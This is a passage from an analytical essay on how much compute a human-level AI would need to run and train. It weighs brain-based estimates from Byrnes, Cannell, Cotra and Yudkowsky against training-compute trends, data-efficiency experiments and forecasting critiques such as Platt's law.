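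He later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly struggled to make the imitation run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which has a clock speed a thousand times higher. In the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs had played the same games with programs that didn't copy every detail of the hardware.

For the brain, Byrnes would reduce the estimate by a factor of perhaps 100, though he explicitly offered no justification for that number. The compute needed to run a human-level mind would then be between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s, and one card could do the arithmetic for at least 80 minds. He left this factor out of his headline estimate as a safety margin.

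How much compute an engineer could save by running the brain's algorithm directly, instead of simulating its neurons, depends on what a spike does. A calculator switches thousands of transistors to do one multiplication, so multiplying directly takes far less compute than simulating the transistors. But if a spike at a synapse already does one useful multiplication, there is no such saving. Engineers would also have to understand the algorithm. Byrnes thought that if he was badly wrong, the most likely reason was that researchers would miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

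Byrnes attempted a rough measurement. GPT-3 takes about 3×10¹¹ FLOP to process a word and learn from it. If the cortex does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the tenth of it that deals with language and concepts uses 3×10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds that Byrnes allowed for a thought. By this count, GPT-3 uses a tenth as much compute. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and graphics programming, replied in the comments that GPT-3 needs more like 8×10¹¹ FLOP and that the brain may need ten times less than Byrnes had allowed, which makes them roughly even. GPT-3's output was also worse than a person's. The comparison therefore puts the compute used by the neural networks of 2020 in the same range as the brain's, but it doesn't show how much more efficient a better design could be.

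A human-level mind might also need less compute on a computer because computers run faster than neurons. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can do only about 100 steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognise a face. It compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky points out that a machine that does 1,000 operations in sequence can imitate one that does 1,000 side by side, but the reverse is not generally true, because extra processors don't help when each step needs the result of the one before. A computer that ran at 100 steps a second might need a billion processors looking up stored answers to run a spreadsheet program, even though the task itself takes little compute. Byrnes suspects that the cerebellum, which has half the brain's neurons, is mostly a workaround for slow signals.

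The argument is sound, but an RTX 4090 is a parallel machine too. It gets its speed by doing tens of thousands of operations at once, so a program that used one long chain of steps would leave most of the card idle. Cannell adds in *Brain Efficiency* that a purely serial computer spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The saving is therefore largest for tasks that need long chains of reasoning and little knowledge, and nobody knows how much of thinking consists of such tasks.

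Yudkowsky similarly argues that adding two 16-bit numbers exactly would take more synapses than transistors, because synapses are noisy. Exact operations can imitate noisy ones far more easily than the reverse. This precision saves compute wherever the brain uses many neurons to average out errors, but not where a rough answer is good enough.

Finally, human brains did not evolve to do science. They have changed very little since people invented science, and some of their capacity goes to things like smell. Paul Christiano, whose energy comparisons Cotra used, used chess to argue this in 2018. A brain "very much smaller than an insect brain" can play chess better than any human, though people once thought the game drew on all of a player's intelligence. Christiano thought that science probably makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that it wasn't clear how much better. An AI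 as smart as a crow but designed for science might do science better than people.

Byrnes checked the claim about insects. A chess network like DeepMind's AlphaZero has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. This shows that chess takes little memory, but not how much arithmetic it takes. Such a network applies most of its parameters at each of the 64 squares, so with 50 million parameters it would do about three billion multiplications to judge one position. At the firing rates Byrnes assumed for people, a bee's brain would do at most a billion operations per second. Playing chess this way takes more arithmetic than running a bee's brain, though much less than running a person's if the program looks at only a few positions.

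### The 286 and the 1995 home computer

Yudkowsky's estimate is much lower than Byrnes's. In an exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got one running on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close.

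Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim. Vision is one problem for the 286. It ran at roughly ten million cycles a second, a hundredth of what Moravec estimated the retina alone needs. One could reply that a mind can do without good eyesight, and Yudkowsky did accept that it might have poorer motor control.

The memory objection is harder to answer. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes of memory, whatever program it runs. That is about 1/600 of Byrnes's first estimate of what a person knows, and Byrnes doubted that it was enough for a world as complicated as ours. A mind can sometimes work out a fact instead of storing it, but that takes extra computation, which a 286 is too slow for. A typical home computer of 1995 also had no more than 16 megabytes of working memory, but it was faster and had a hard disk of several hundred megabytes.

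### Is the brain close to the limit?

Yudkowsky also argued that biology is not very efficient. After each spike, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane. He put the brain's energy use at about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum for its computation.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain's energy use is close to the thermodynamic limit. Signals lose energy over every nanometre of wire they travel. Synapses also do more than switch on and off. Cannell thinks the more precise ones do something like an 8-bit multiplication, which takes about 100,000 charged particles in an analogue device. He estimates that the wiring needs about 1 watt and the synapses between 0.1 and 1 watt, while the whole brain runs on about 10. The brain probably runs slowly to save energy too, since one that ran a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts and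 would overheat. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) later accused Yudkowsky of not understanding how the thermodynamic limit works.

Critics replied that these limits apply only to conventional computers. Optical or superconducting wires could lose much less energy, and a reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use even less. Cannell doesn't deny this but considers such machines impractical for the near future. The critics also pointed out that his argument against a smaller brain used a formula for objects that cool by radiating heat, whereas blood cools a brain by direct contact.

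Even if Cannell is right about energy, it isn't clear that this matters to a forecaster. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* noted that somebody could build a brain the size of a factory. Byrnes calculated that a computer using 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would cost about $2 an hour to run. More importantly, the energy used per operation doesn't determine how many operations a task needs. Each synapse could use as little energy as physics allows while the brain did a hundred times more operations than the task required.

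Cannell's evidence on the second question is weaker. People recognise complex scenes in between a dozen and a hundred steps, which he thinks is close to the minimum. Artificial networks trained on natural images also learn much the same features as the first stage of the visual cortex, which suggests that both have found a good solution. But vision is a very old skill, and Cannell concedes that the brain is probably inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. He also leaves aside the methods people use to discover new physics, so the argument about science largely stands.

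### What graphics cards do badly

Cannell's estimate of how much arithmetic the brain does is close to Byrnes's, and he thinks Carlsmith's range is needlessly wide. He counts 2×10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once every two seconds and performing one to ten operations each time, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. He objects to the one-card claim because of what a graphics card can do with its advertised speed.

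A graphics card reaches that speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers and reuses each number many times after fetching it. A brain is sparse, meaning that most possible connections don't exist and most synapses are idle at any moment. Commenting on Byrnes's post, Cannell estimated that running a brain on a card would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁴, because the card would have to fill in the missing connections with zeros and update everything 100 times a second. A card running a single mind would also use each number only once, then wait for the next to arrive from memory. Cannell put the necessary memory traffic at 10¹⁴ bytes a second, 100 times the capacity of an RTX 4090. *Brain Efficiency* identifies storage as the problem and puts the number of cards needed at about 1,000.

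Byrnes replied that a mind needn't store a number for every synapse if it knows only 10 gigabytes' worth of facts. Cannell answered that compactly stored information takes more computation to use. For example, one kind of neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all its parameters to draw a single point. A bulkier format lets a program look the point up directly. Byrnes thought GPT-3 was evidence against this, because it is far more compact than the brain and doesn't seem to need more arithmetic per thought.

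Byrnes and Cannell disagree about the cost of the hardware needed to run the first copy of a human-level mind. At the RTX 4090's price, it would be $1,600 for Byrnes, who expects to need one card, and about $1.6 million for Cannell, who expects to need 1,000. But Cannell says his 1,000 cards could run 1,000 copies at once, with each number fetched from memory serving all of them, which works out to one card per mind, as Byrnes expected. Neither could prove his estimate without a working design.

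### Cotra's adjustment

Cotra raised the brain estimate because she thought the algorithms of 2020 were less efficient than brains. David Schneider-Joseph criticised her evidence in a 2026 comment on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, and Alexander reprinted the comment in *Open Thread 422*. According to the comment, Cotra put human technology about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Her reference points included dialysis machines, which use about 1,000 times as much energy as kidneys, and solar panels, which are more efficient than leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, however much algorithms had changed. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

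It's a good objection. One of the reference points, the number of FLOP a graphics chip does per watt, at least concerns computers, but it measures the hardware's energy efficiency, not how many operations an algorithm needs. A comparison like Byrnes's between GPT-3 and the language areas of the cortex is crude, but its result would change if the algorithms did.

The objection doesn't show what the right adjustment is, and Cotra ended up using one order of magnitude, not 2.5. Running a mind was already affordable with that adjustment, so removing it would matter little there. But it would lower her training estimate by a factor of about 63, or about 4,000 if Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ is right.

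## How much compute a human-level mind needs to learn

A brain learns while it runs, so we can estimate the compute in a person's upbringing by multiplying the brain's speed by the length of the upbringing. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so Cotra's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives a total of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cannell gives a range of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, and Byrnes's brain estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s gives the bottom of that range. An RTX 4090 delivers about 5×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over three years, so compute in that range would cost between $20,000 and $2 million.

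Most of Cotra's anchors are far higher than the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime. The medians of her three neural network anchors are between 10 million and 100 trillion times that amount.

Cotra considered two ways that something close to the lifetime figure could be enough. First, the model could be small, running at 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP/s with about as many parameters, and could learn from samples of one to ten seconds. Her formula then gives between 10²³ and 7×10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the lifetime figure. She thought this quite unlikely, because such a model would have to be much more efficient than a brain. Yet 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s is also Byrnes's speculative estimate for a mind that runs the brain's algorithm directly. Second, a brain-sized model could learn from far less experience than expected from the trend in neural networks. Cotra knew of no plausible way to achieve that quickly.

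### Years of training per year of work

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes compares the compute needed to train a mind with the compute needed to run it. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as the engineer's brain then uses in a year of work. He cites Karnofsky's estimate that the same ratio for AI might be "several hundred million". The two ratios differ by about seven orders of magnitude. Byrnes's main explanation is only that "different algorithms are different".

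A figure like several hundred million years could come from Cotra's formula. Dividing training compute by running compute gives the number of samples times the length of each, which is the total experience the model needs. Her transformative model needs 6.5×10¹⁴ samples. If each lasts 32 seconds, the total is about 660 million years.

Nobody has trained such a model. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of text, 150 times as much experience as Byrnes's engineer has. So only about two of the seven orders of magnitude come from comparing people with a language model that existed when Cotra wrote. The other five come from extrapolating to a much bigger model, assuming that the samples needed grow almost in proportion to the parameters. The gap is real, but most of its size depends on that assumption, which may not hold for a better learning method.

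The researcher Carl Shulman suggests instead that people may die before they finish learning, an explanation Byrnes later added to his post. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study examined how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data, and recommended about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text for each parameter. By that rule, a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses should train on 2×10¹⁵ tokens. At ten tokens a second, Cannell's estimate of the speed of human thought, that would take about six million years, far longer than our ancestors could have lived, however useful the extra learning might have been.

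Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it is most of the explanation. He doesn't think the brain's memory is big enough to need so much training, and he points out that people's skills tend to level off. He also sees little reason to expect the Chinchilla rule to hold for the cortex, which learns differently from a language model. Shulman's argument explains why people get so little training, but not why 20 years of it is enough to produce an engineer.

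### What evolution could have contributed

The way children learn suggests that a much better way of learning exists. The usual objection is that evolution had already trained the brain, so a lifetime's compute is only the last part of the total. Cotra suggested that babies may be born with some idea of what faces look like, how languages work, where one object ends and another begins, and how objects move. She also thought that evolution had improved the brain's layout, its motivations and the rules by which its synapses change over hundreds of millions of generations.

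Evolution could pass on what it learned only through the genome, which holds 750 megabytes. That is one bit for every 17,000 synapses, even if we take the lower synapse count and ignore the instructions for the rest of the body. GPT-3's parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up more than 450 times as much space. Evolution therefore can't have passed down a trained network, as a company does when it releases a model, but it could have passed down a learning method, a layout for the brain, and a modest number of instincts and expectations.

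But a small amount of information can still take a lot of computation to find. A random password of 20 characters fills only 20 bytes, and no existing computer could guess it within the age of the universe. We can infer from the size of the genome that most of what an adult knows was learned after conception, but not how much searching it took to find a genome that could learn it.

Evolution's contribution was therefore more like research than like training. Each child inherits the result without repeating the search, and AI developers would likewise need to find an equally good method only once. Cotra and Byrnes disagree about how developers would find it. Cotra expected them to rely on an enormous training run, and even her genome anchor comes to 3×10³³ FLOP. Byrnes thinks the brain's inherited design may be simple enough for a small team of programmers to work out by trial and error, though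 nobody has yet shown that a small team can do this. If he is right, the compute requirement is close to the lifetime figure, and what developers lack is an insight.

### How much language people get

People learn from much less language than today's models do. Cotra put the speed of conversation at about 2.5 words a second. Someone who listens or reads at that speed for three hours a day takes in about ten million words a year, or 300 million by the age of 30. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much.

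Cannell counts ten tokens for every second of life, or ten billion by about age 30. By that count, GPT-3's training data amounted to only a few dozen lifetimes, and he guessed that GPT-4's may have amounted to a thousand. His figure treats all thought as if it were text, while my figure of 300 million words errs the other way by leaving out everything a child learns by looking, touching and trying things.

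The same compute can train a brain-sized model for one lifetime or a model a hundred times smaller for far longer, but Cannell thinks the results differ. He wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had far more factual knowledge than any person but seemed to lack much of an expert's ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

A researcher whom Byrnes consulted suggested that brains hold 100 to 1,000 times less information than language models, but have far more synapses than they need to store it, and that the surplus helps them learn from less data. Byrnes later proposed that this is because a learner with spare capacity can keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses until the evidence favours one of them. If this is right, the brain needs less experience because it is big, but a big model uses more compute for every second of experience.

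### Learning more from less text

AI companies have a practical reason to care about this, because they are running short of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the compute used for training quadruples. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), training on the same text for up to four passes is nearly as good as training on new text, but the benefit fades quickly after that.

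Kim and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. That many tokens is about 15 years of language at ten million words a year. With the standard method, more passes over the text and more parameters eventually made the models worse, because they memorised the text instead of learning general patterns. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

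The researchers fixed this mainly by strengthening weight decay, a routine adjustment that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Bigger models then did better again, as expected from the idea about spare capacity. Using an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, helped further. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers estimated that unlimited compute would raise this factor to 5.17.

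They also trained a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight models of that size, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. This also fits Byrnes's suggestion, since the extra capacity helped during learning but was mostly unnecessary afterwards.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further with 100 million tokens and a model of 1.8 billion parameters. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, and saved a copy of the model each time the rate reached a low point. After a warm-up period, each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before. The final system combines the copies, giving more weight to those that contribute most.

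| Method | Text | Total passes over the text | Gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 200 million tokens | at least 40 | 3.75× |
| Mandal and colleagues, ordinary ensemble of eight | 100 million tokens | 256 | about 10× |
| Mandal and colleagues, new method | 100 million tokens | 256 | about 12× |
| Mandal and colleagues, new method | 100 million tokens | 960 | about 12.9× |

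The two teams used different baselines, so their gains are not directly comparable. A large gain in data efficiency can also correspond to a fairly small improvement in prediction. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), which tests training on long documents of synthetic text, uses this formula for the standard method's error, with *D* in billions of tokens:

error = 1.30 / *D*^0.23 + 1.89

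Doubling the training text removes only about 15% of the part of the error that more text can reduce, so a method can count as twice as data-efficient after a modest reduction in error.

These methods need less text but more compute. If ordinary training could match the best result in the table with a model of the same size and one pass over 12.9 times as much new text, the 960 passes would take about 74 times as much compute as that single pass. Mandal and colleagues matched the ordinary ensemble of eight with 56 passes instead of 256, but that ensemble already uses a lot of compute.

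The experiments are evidence that networks can learn from much less text than they usually do. Cotra had doubted that this would happen quickly. The experiments don't show that learning needs less compute. They also used small models, and a factor of 13 is far less than the thousandfold difference between the amount of text GPT-3 was trained on and the amount a person reads.

### Training runs larger than a lifetime

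The largest training runs now use far more compute than a human upbringing. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its successor, Grok 4, had the largest training run Epoch AI lists.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes, at 10²⁴ FLOP each |
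|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 10²³ | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 | 3.1×10²³ | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 21 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | 500 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, as adjusted | 10²⁸ | 10,000 |
| Cotra's short-horizon anchor | 10³¹ | 10 million |
| Cotra's medium-horizon anchor | 3×10³⁴ | 30 billion |

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the top of Cannell's range for a person.

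If a lifetime's compute were enough with current methods, one of these models should have matched people in all areas soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. None did, so Cotra was right to set her lifetime anchor well above the compute a brain uses in a lifetime. Her adjusted median of 10²⁸ FLOP is 20 times Grok 4's training compute, and at the recent rate, training compute grows that much in a little under two years.

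The same fact also supports the case for progress through insight. Anyone who knew how to make a computer learn as a brain does could already get many times the compute needed. Whatever advantage people still have must come from something other than total compute, such as a better learning method, what they inherit from evolution, richer experience or the brain's faster access to memory, but we can't tell which from the compute totals.

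Neither side of the comparison includes the compute used to find the method. Epoch AI's figures cover only a model's final training run. It found that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. The lifetime figure likewise leaves out the trial and error of evolution.

### Capability in proportion to compute

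Cannell accepts the low lifetime figure but rejects the idea that a great insight is missing. In his model, a system's intelligence is proportional to the total compute used to train it, if its design is flexible enough and its learning procedure works properly. He thinks that by the 1990s researchers had discovered much of what was needed and mostly lacked the hardware.

Cannell's main evidence is that the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain. He estimates that it is about three times bigger and learns over a childhood about three times longer, which with minor adjustments makes ten times the training compute. That was enough for language, which let people build on what others had learned. In his view, human-level AI needs little compute because the brain's method is nothing special. He predicted in 2023 that it would take about as much training compute as GPT-4.

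Taken literally, this prediction has not held up, because many models have since passed GPT-4's level. Cannell had already offered a partial defence: a brain also moves 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes in and out of memory over 30 years, and graphics chips do 100 to 1,000 times fewer memory operations than arithmetic operations. By that measure, GPT-4 was still well below most of the human range. But the same conversion puts Grok 4 at 5×10²³ to 5×10²⁴, inside the range, so this defence of Cannell's model won't work for much longer.

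AlphaStar shows another weakness. Training it took about as much compute as the low estimate for a human upbringing, and it learned to play only one video game. At Cotra's figure of 10¹² FLOP/s, a mouse's brain does less than a thousandth as much computation in two years, yet a mouse can find food, avoid cats and raise young. Cannell could reply that his model applies only to systems with broad training. That seems fair, but then we can predict capability from compute only if we also specify what the system learns from and how well it learns.

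### Two meanings of "horizon"

Cotra's anchors also depend on horizon length, and some people have tried to test them with results from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Cotra's horizon length instead concerns how soon feedback comes during training. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the discussion of horizons back to her report.

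A model's horizon length can be very different from the length of the tasks it can do. A language model that learns by predicting the next word has a horizon length of about one word, even if it can later write a program that would take a person an afternoon.

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's report, Scott Alexander uses METR's results to test her anchors. Models could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were working through tasks that take hours, and were about to reach tasks that take a day. Since they were not yet transformative, he considers the short-horizon anchor "ruled out". He also doubts that AI will need a horizon of years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks. He cites the AI Futures team's guess that AI could begin seriously improving itself at a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months.

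His argument against the short-horizon anchor fails because the anchor doesn't imply that today's models should be transformative. Under that anchor, training transformative AI would take about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Training Grok 4 took a 20,000th of that, and better algorithms have closed only part of the gap.

If anything, METR's results support short horizons. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word went on to do tasks that take people hours, which is the kind of generalisation Cotra thought might make long samples unnecessary. But since 2024 companies have also trained models on problems where feedback comes only after a long attempt, which makes the evidence less clear. By Cotra's conversion, a 10,000-word attempt lasts about 50 subjective minutes, which is in her medium range. Even so, these models reached hour-long tasks with less than a ten-millionth of the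 compute in her medium-horizon anchor. This is a reason to give less weight to the long-horizon anchor, though a model that can finish a day's work may still be unable to learn a new profession over several months, the ability that led Cotra to expect long horizons.

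## The argument that knowledge changes the compute requirement

Yudkowsky, who has written about superhuman AI since the 1990s, thinks compute-based forecasts are worthless because the compute required keeps changing as people learn more about building minds. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues with imaginary versions of Moravec in 1988, someone on the internet in 2006 who has added up all the computation in evolution, and Open Philanthropy in 2020. He wrote all the parts himself, so the replies are his guesses at what his opponents would say, though some of the real opponents responded later.

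The argument has five premises.

1. The date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at that level of knowledge.
2. Forecasters can graph only the hardware. Nobody has a good measure of the knowledge, and nobody knows how much hardware goes with each level of it.
3. Biology can't fill the gap. Brains and evolution use computation so differently from the first human-level AI that we can't infer its needs from theirs.
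4. Knowledge accumulates, so the hardware requirement keeps falling.
5. Much of that fall will come from methods the forecaster can't name, and not from faster versions of today's methods.

Yudkowsky concludes from the first three that a biological estimate is no use for predicting when AI will arrive, and from the last two that Cotra's dates are too late. The second conclusion is much harder to defend.

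Yudkowsky illustrates the problem of not knowing the requirement with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, by which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is exactly true and the smartest people have an IQ of 190. A forecaster who thinks it currently takes an IQ of 200 will expect disaster in 15 years, but if it really takes 250, the wait is 90 years. Knowing the rate of decline doesn't help without knowing the current level, and he thinks five different ways of guessing that level, each with wide error bars, are no better than one.

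### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and engineers have been able to supply a computer with that much power since the 1940s. Yudkowsky asks whether we should therefore have expected human-level AI then. That forecast would have been wrong by decades, so matching the resources a brain uses is not a valid way to forecast AI in general.

The energy version sounds absurd because people know roughly how neurons and chips use energy, and can see how little the two have in common. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation. Yudkowsky thinks this ignorance doesn't justify estimating one from the other, and that comparing their computation would look just as silly if people knew more.

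Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten describes an imaginary Victorian scientist trying to predict when people will build spaceships. The moon travels through space, so he calculates when ships will be as big as the moon. The longest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ship lengths were doubling about every 18 years. Ships therefore need 10.8 more doublings, based on a figure for the moon's diameter that is wrong by a factor of ten, and the first spaceship arrives in 2052. Alexander admits that he fudged the numbers to match Cotra's date and says it was easy to do.

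AI improves with more compute, whereas a lack of length was never what kept ships out of space. Karnofsky made roughly this reply to the argument about power consumption. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had steadily improved as its useful power consumption grew, if it had begun to recognise speech and images as its consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of a brain's, and if nobody had a better measure. He thinks computation meets these conditions. He also thinks AI showed insect-like abilities when it used about as much computation as an insect, but this is harder to check. Cotra had judged AlphaStar about as impressive as a honeybee, and Alexander asked which tasks this comparison was based on.

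The 20-watt comparison shows that matching a brain's use of a resource proves nothing without some further reason to think the resource matters. The link between compute and performance is such a reason, so it makes sense to measure progress in FLOP rather than watts, but the link doesn't tell us how many FLOP are enough. Yudkowsky argues to his imaginary Moravec that if engineers could match a brain's abilities soon after matching its computing power, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at seeing and moving like spiders.

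### From evolution's cost towards one brain's

Yudkowsky suggests that people who insist on using biology use two figures instead of one. The first is the computation evolution used to invent brains, which is 10⁴³ operations in his dialogue and 10⁴¹ in Cotra's report. The second is the computation a single brain uses. In his view, the compute requirement starts near the first figure and moves towards the second as people learn more.

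A researcher in 1960 with unlimited computing power might have had no quicker way to get AI than to breed programs at random until some of them turned out smart, which would have taken roughly as much computation as evolution did. By 2020 researchers had gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which calculates the direction in which to adjust each parameter instead of trying changes blindly. Yudkowsky credits it with reducing the compute requirement by ten orders of magnitude, from 10⁴³ to about 10³³ FLOP, which is not far below Cotra's medium-horizon median. The requirement would have to fall by another nine orders of magnitude to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs while growing up.

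Yudkowsky would not want anyone to extrapolate from this picture, but its drop of ten orders of magnitude between 1960 and 2020 implies that the requirement halved about every 1.8 years. Cotra assumed a halving every two to three years, so they hardly disagree about the average pace. They disagree much more about how far the requirement can fall. On the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra let better algorithms reduce it by at most a factor of 1,000, while Yudkowsky's picture leaves room for a factor of a billion. But at 1.8 years per halving, algorithms alone would take until about 2074 to achieve that billionfold reduction, so the picture supports a much earlier date only if progress speeds up or comes in jumps.

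Yudkowsky himself calls it "nothing but a clever argument", meant for people who will make the mistake of anchoring on biology anyway. He prefers to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

### Methods nobody can name

He has a better argument for jumps, which comes from the history of AI. When Moravec was writing, a typical AI program was a hand-written search procedure. A chess program, for example, could play as soon as someone had written it. It didn't need a long training phase, so Moravec had little reason to include one in his forecast.

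Nineteen years later the field had moved to learning from data, but not yet in the modern way. The winning entry of 2007 in the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. A team today would ask why they didn't train one big model instead. Yudkowsky explains that in 2007 wider neural networks hardly helped and deeper ones didn't work at all, so nobody had a standard way to turn much more compute into better results. Forecasters started to think about enormous training runs only after deep learning provided one.

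He sees no reason to think this is the last such change. Researchers look for the cheapest and fastest way to get results, and Cotra's brain-sized network is extremely expensive, so they have every incentive to find another method before anyone can afford that one. His example of a possible next step was mixture-of-experts, a technique for training a network in separate pieces. He chose it because he didn't expect it to lead to progress, and he didn't want to publicize an idea that might.

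Cotra could answer that her model already includes algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky replies that people will use a different method, not a faster version of the same one, and he thinks her halving times fail badly when applied to past systems such as AlphaGo. Alexander reads Cotra as allowing for ordinary progress in algorithms but not for changes of paradigm.

There is an awkward fact here for Yudkowsky. By his own account, the last paradigm change *raised* the amount of compute people used. Deep learning needs far more of it than earlier methods did, and in return it saves programmers from having to know how to solve the problem themselves. To see how this fits with a falling requirement, it helps to define the requirement more carefully:

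compute required in a given year = cost of the cheapest method, among those known that year, that would actually work

The compute requirement is the minimum across all known methods, so a new method can't raise it unless people forget an old one. It seems likely that no earlier method could have produced human-level AI with a similar amount of compute, in which case deep learning lowered the requirement. But people's estimates of the requirement went up. Moravec thought a machine that did 10¹³ operations a second would be enough, while Cotra thought training it would also take something like 10³⁴ FLOP. New knowledge can lower the true requirement while revealing that earlier estimates were too low, so the next big discovery in AI won't necessarily bring forecasts forward.

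### Thirty years

Yudkowsky also doubts that Cotra's date came from her calculations. He cites the writer Charles Platt, who observed that people always forecast human-level AI to be thirty years away. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge told a NASA audience to expect superhuman intelligence within thirty years, though he cited Platt in the same speech and may have been joking. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off was 2020. Cotra's median forecast was 32 years away. Yudkowsky suspects that thirty years sounds reasonable to people, and that a model with enough adjustable inputs will end up producing that figure.

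In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes an attempt to check Platt's law. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, fitted a trend line to dated forecasts that AI Impacts had collected going back decades. The match with the law was poor, but it improved when he dropped every forecast later than 2100, which left a median wait of 25 years. Alexander points out that any collection of forecasts has some median wait, so 25 years does not by itself discredit them. He also considered a weaker version of the law, that the expected date recedes by about one year per year. That looks true comparing 1960 with today, but not obviously true since 1980.

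The agreement between forecasts made Alexander more nervous. Four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, although their compute requirements were very different. The median on Metaculus was also 2052, and an earlier survey of 352 AI experts had given 2062. When he changed Cotra's weights, her budget limit and all three growth rates, some in each direction, the median moved only to about 2065. An optimist would take this agreement as a sign that many methods are converging on the truth, while a pessimist would suspect everybody of fudging towards the same answer.

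Karnofsky denied that the report leads readers to a forecast of thirty years. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and estimated 15 or less. He also thought "a few decades" had been a good forecast for some time. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 will have been good by the standards of long-range technology forecasting.

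Platt's law is a reason to distrust the many judgement calls in Cotra's model, but not to expect AI earlier than she did. The old forecasts whose dates have passed mostly failed by predicting AI too early, so if Cotra repeated their mistake, AI should come after 2052.

### Birds and planes

People who expect AI to take a long time often point to things that brains do and neural networks don't, such as learning from few examples or rewiring themselves after an injury. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), compares them to someone in the late 1800s who doubted that people would soon fly. That person could have named many things about birds that nobody understood. For example, birds soared for long distances without flapping, and some observers guessed that buzzards were sucking a "mysterious essence of upness from the air". Planes then flew without flapping or feathers, and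 with much worse energy efficiency than birds.

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, explains why evolution produces intricate designs even when a crude one would do. A brain ten times bigger would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder. A childhood ten times longer would give predators many more chances to kill an animal before it matured. Evolution therefore favored designs that got more out of a small brain and a short childhood, whereas an AI company can buy more chips. Human brains would look just as complicated even if a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain were enough for human-level AI.

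This supports Yudkowsky's view that engineers needn't copy biology, but Kokotajlo's evidence about timing counts against him. Kokotajlo had heard that the Wright brothers flew first because of insights from watching birds and a lot of wind tunnel testing. He had an assistant collect the power and weight of early engines. Their power-to-weight ratio had been improving for decades, and it reached that of bird muscle at about the time of the first powered flight. Kokotajlo concludes that insight helped decide who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. A forecaster who compared engines with birds would have got the date about right, though Yudkowsky calls this kind of comparison a trick that never works.

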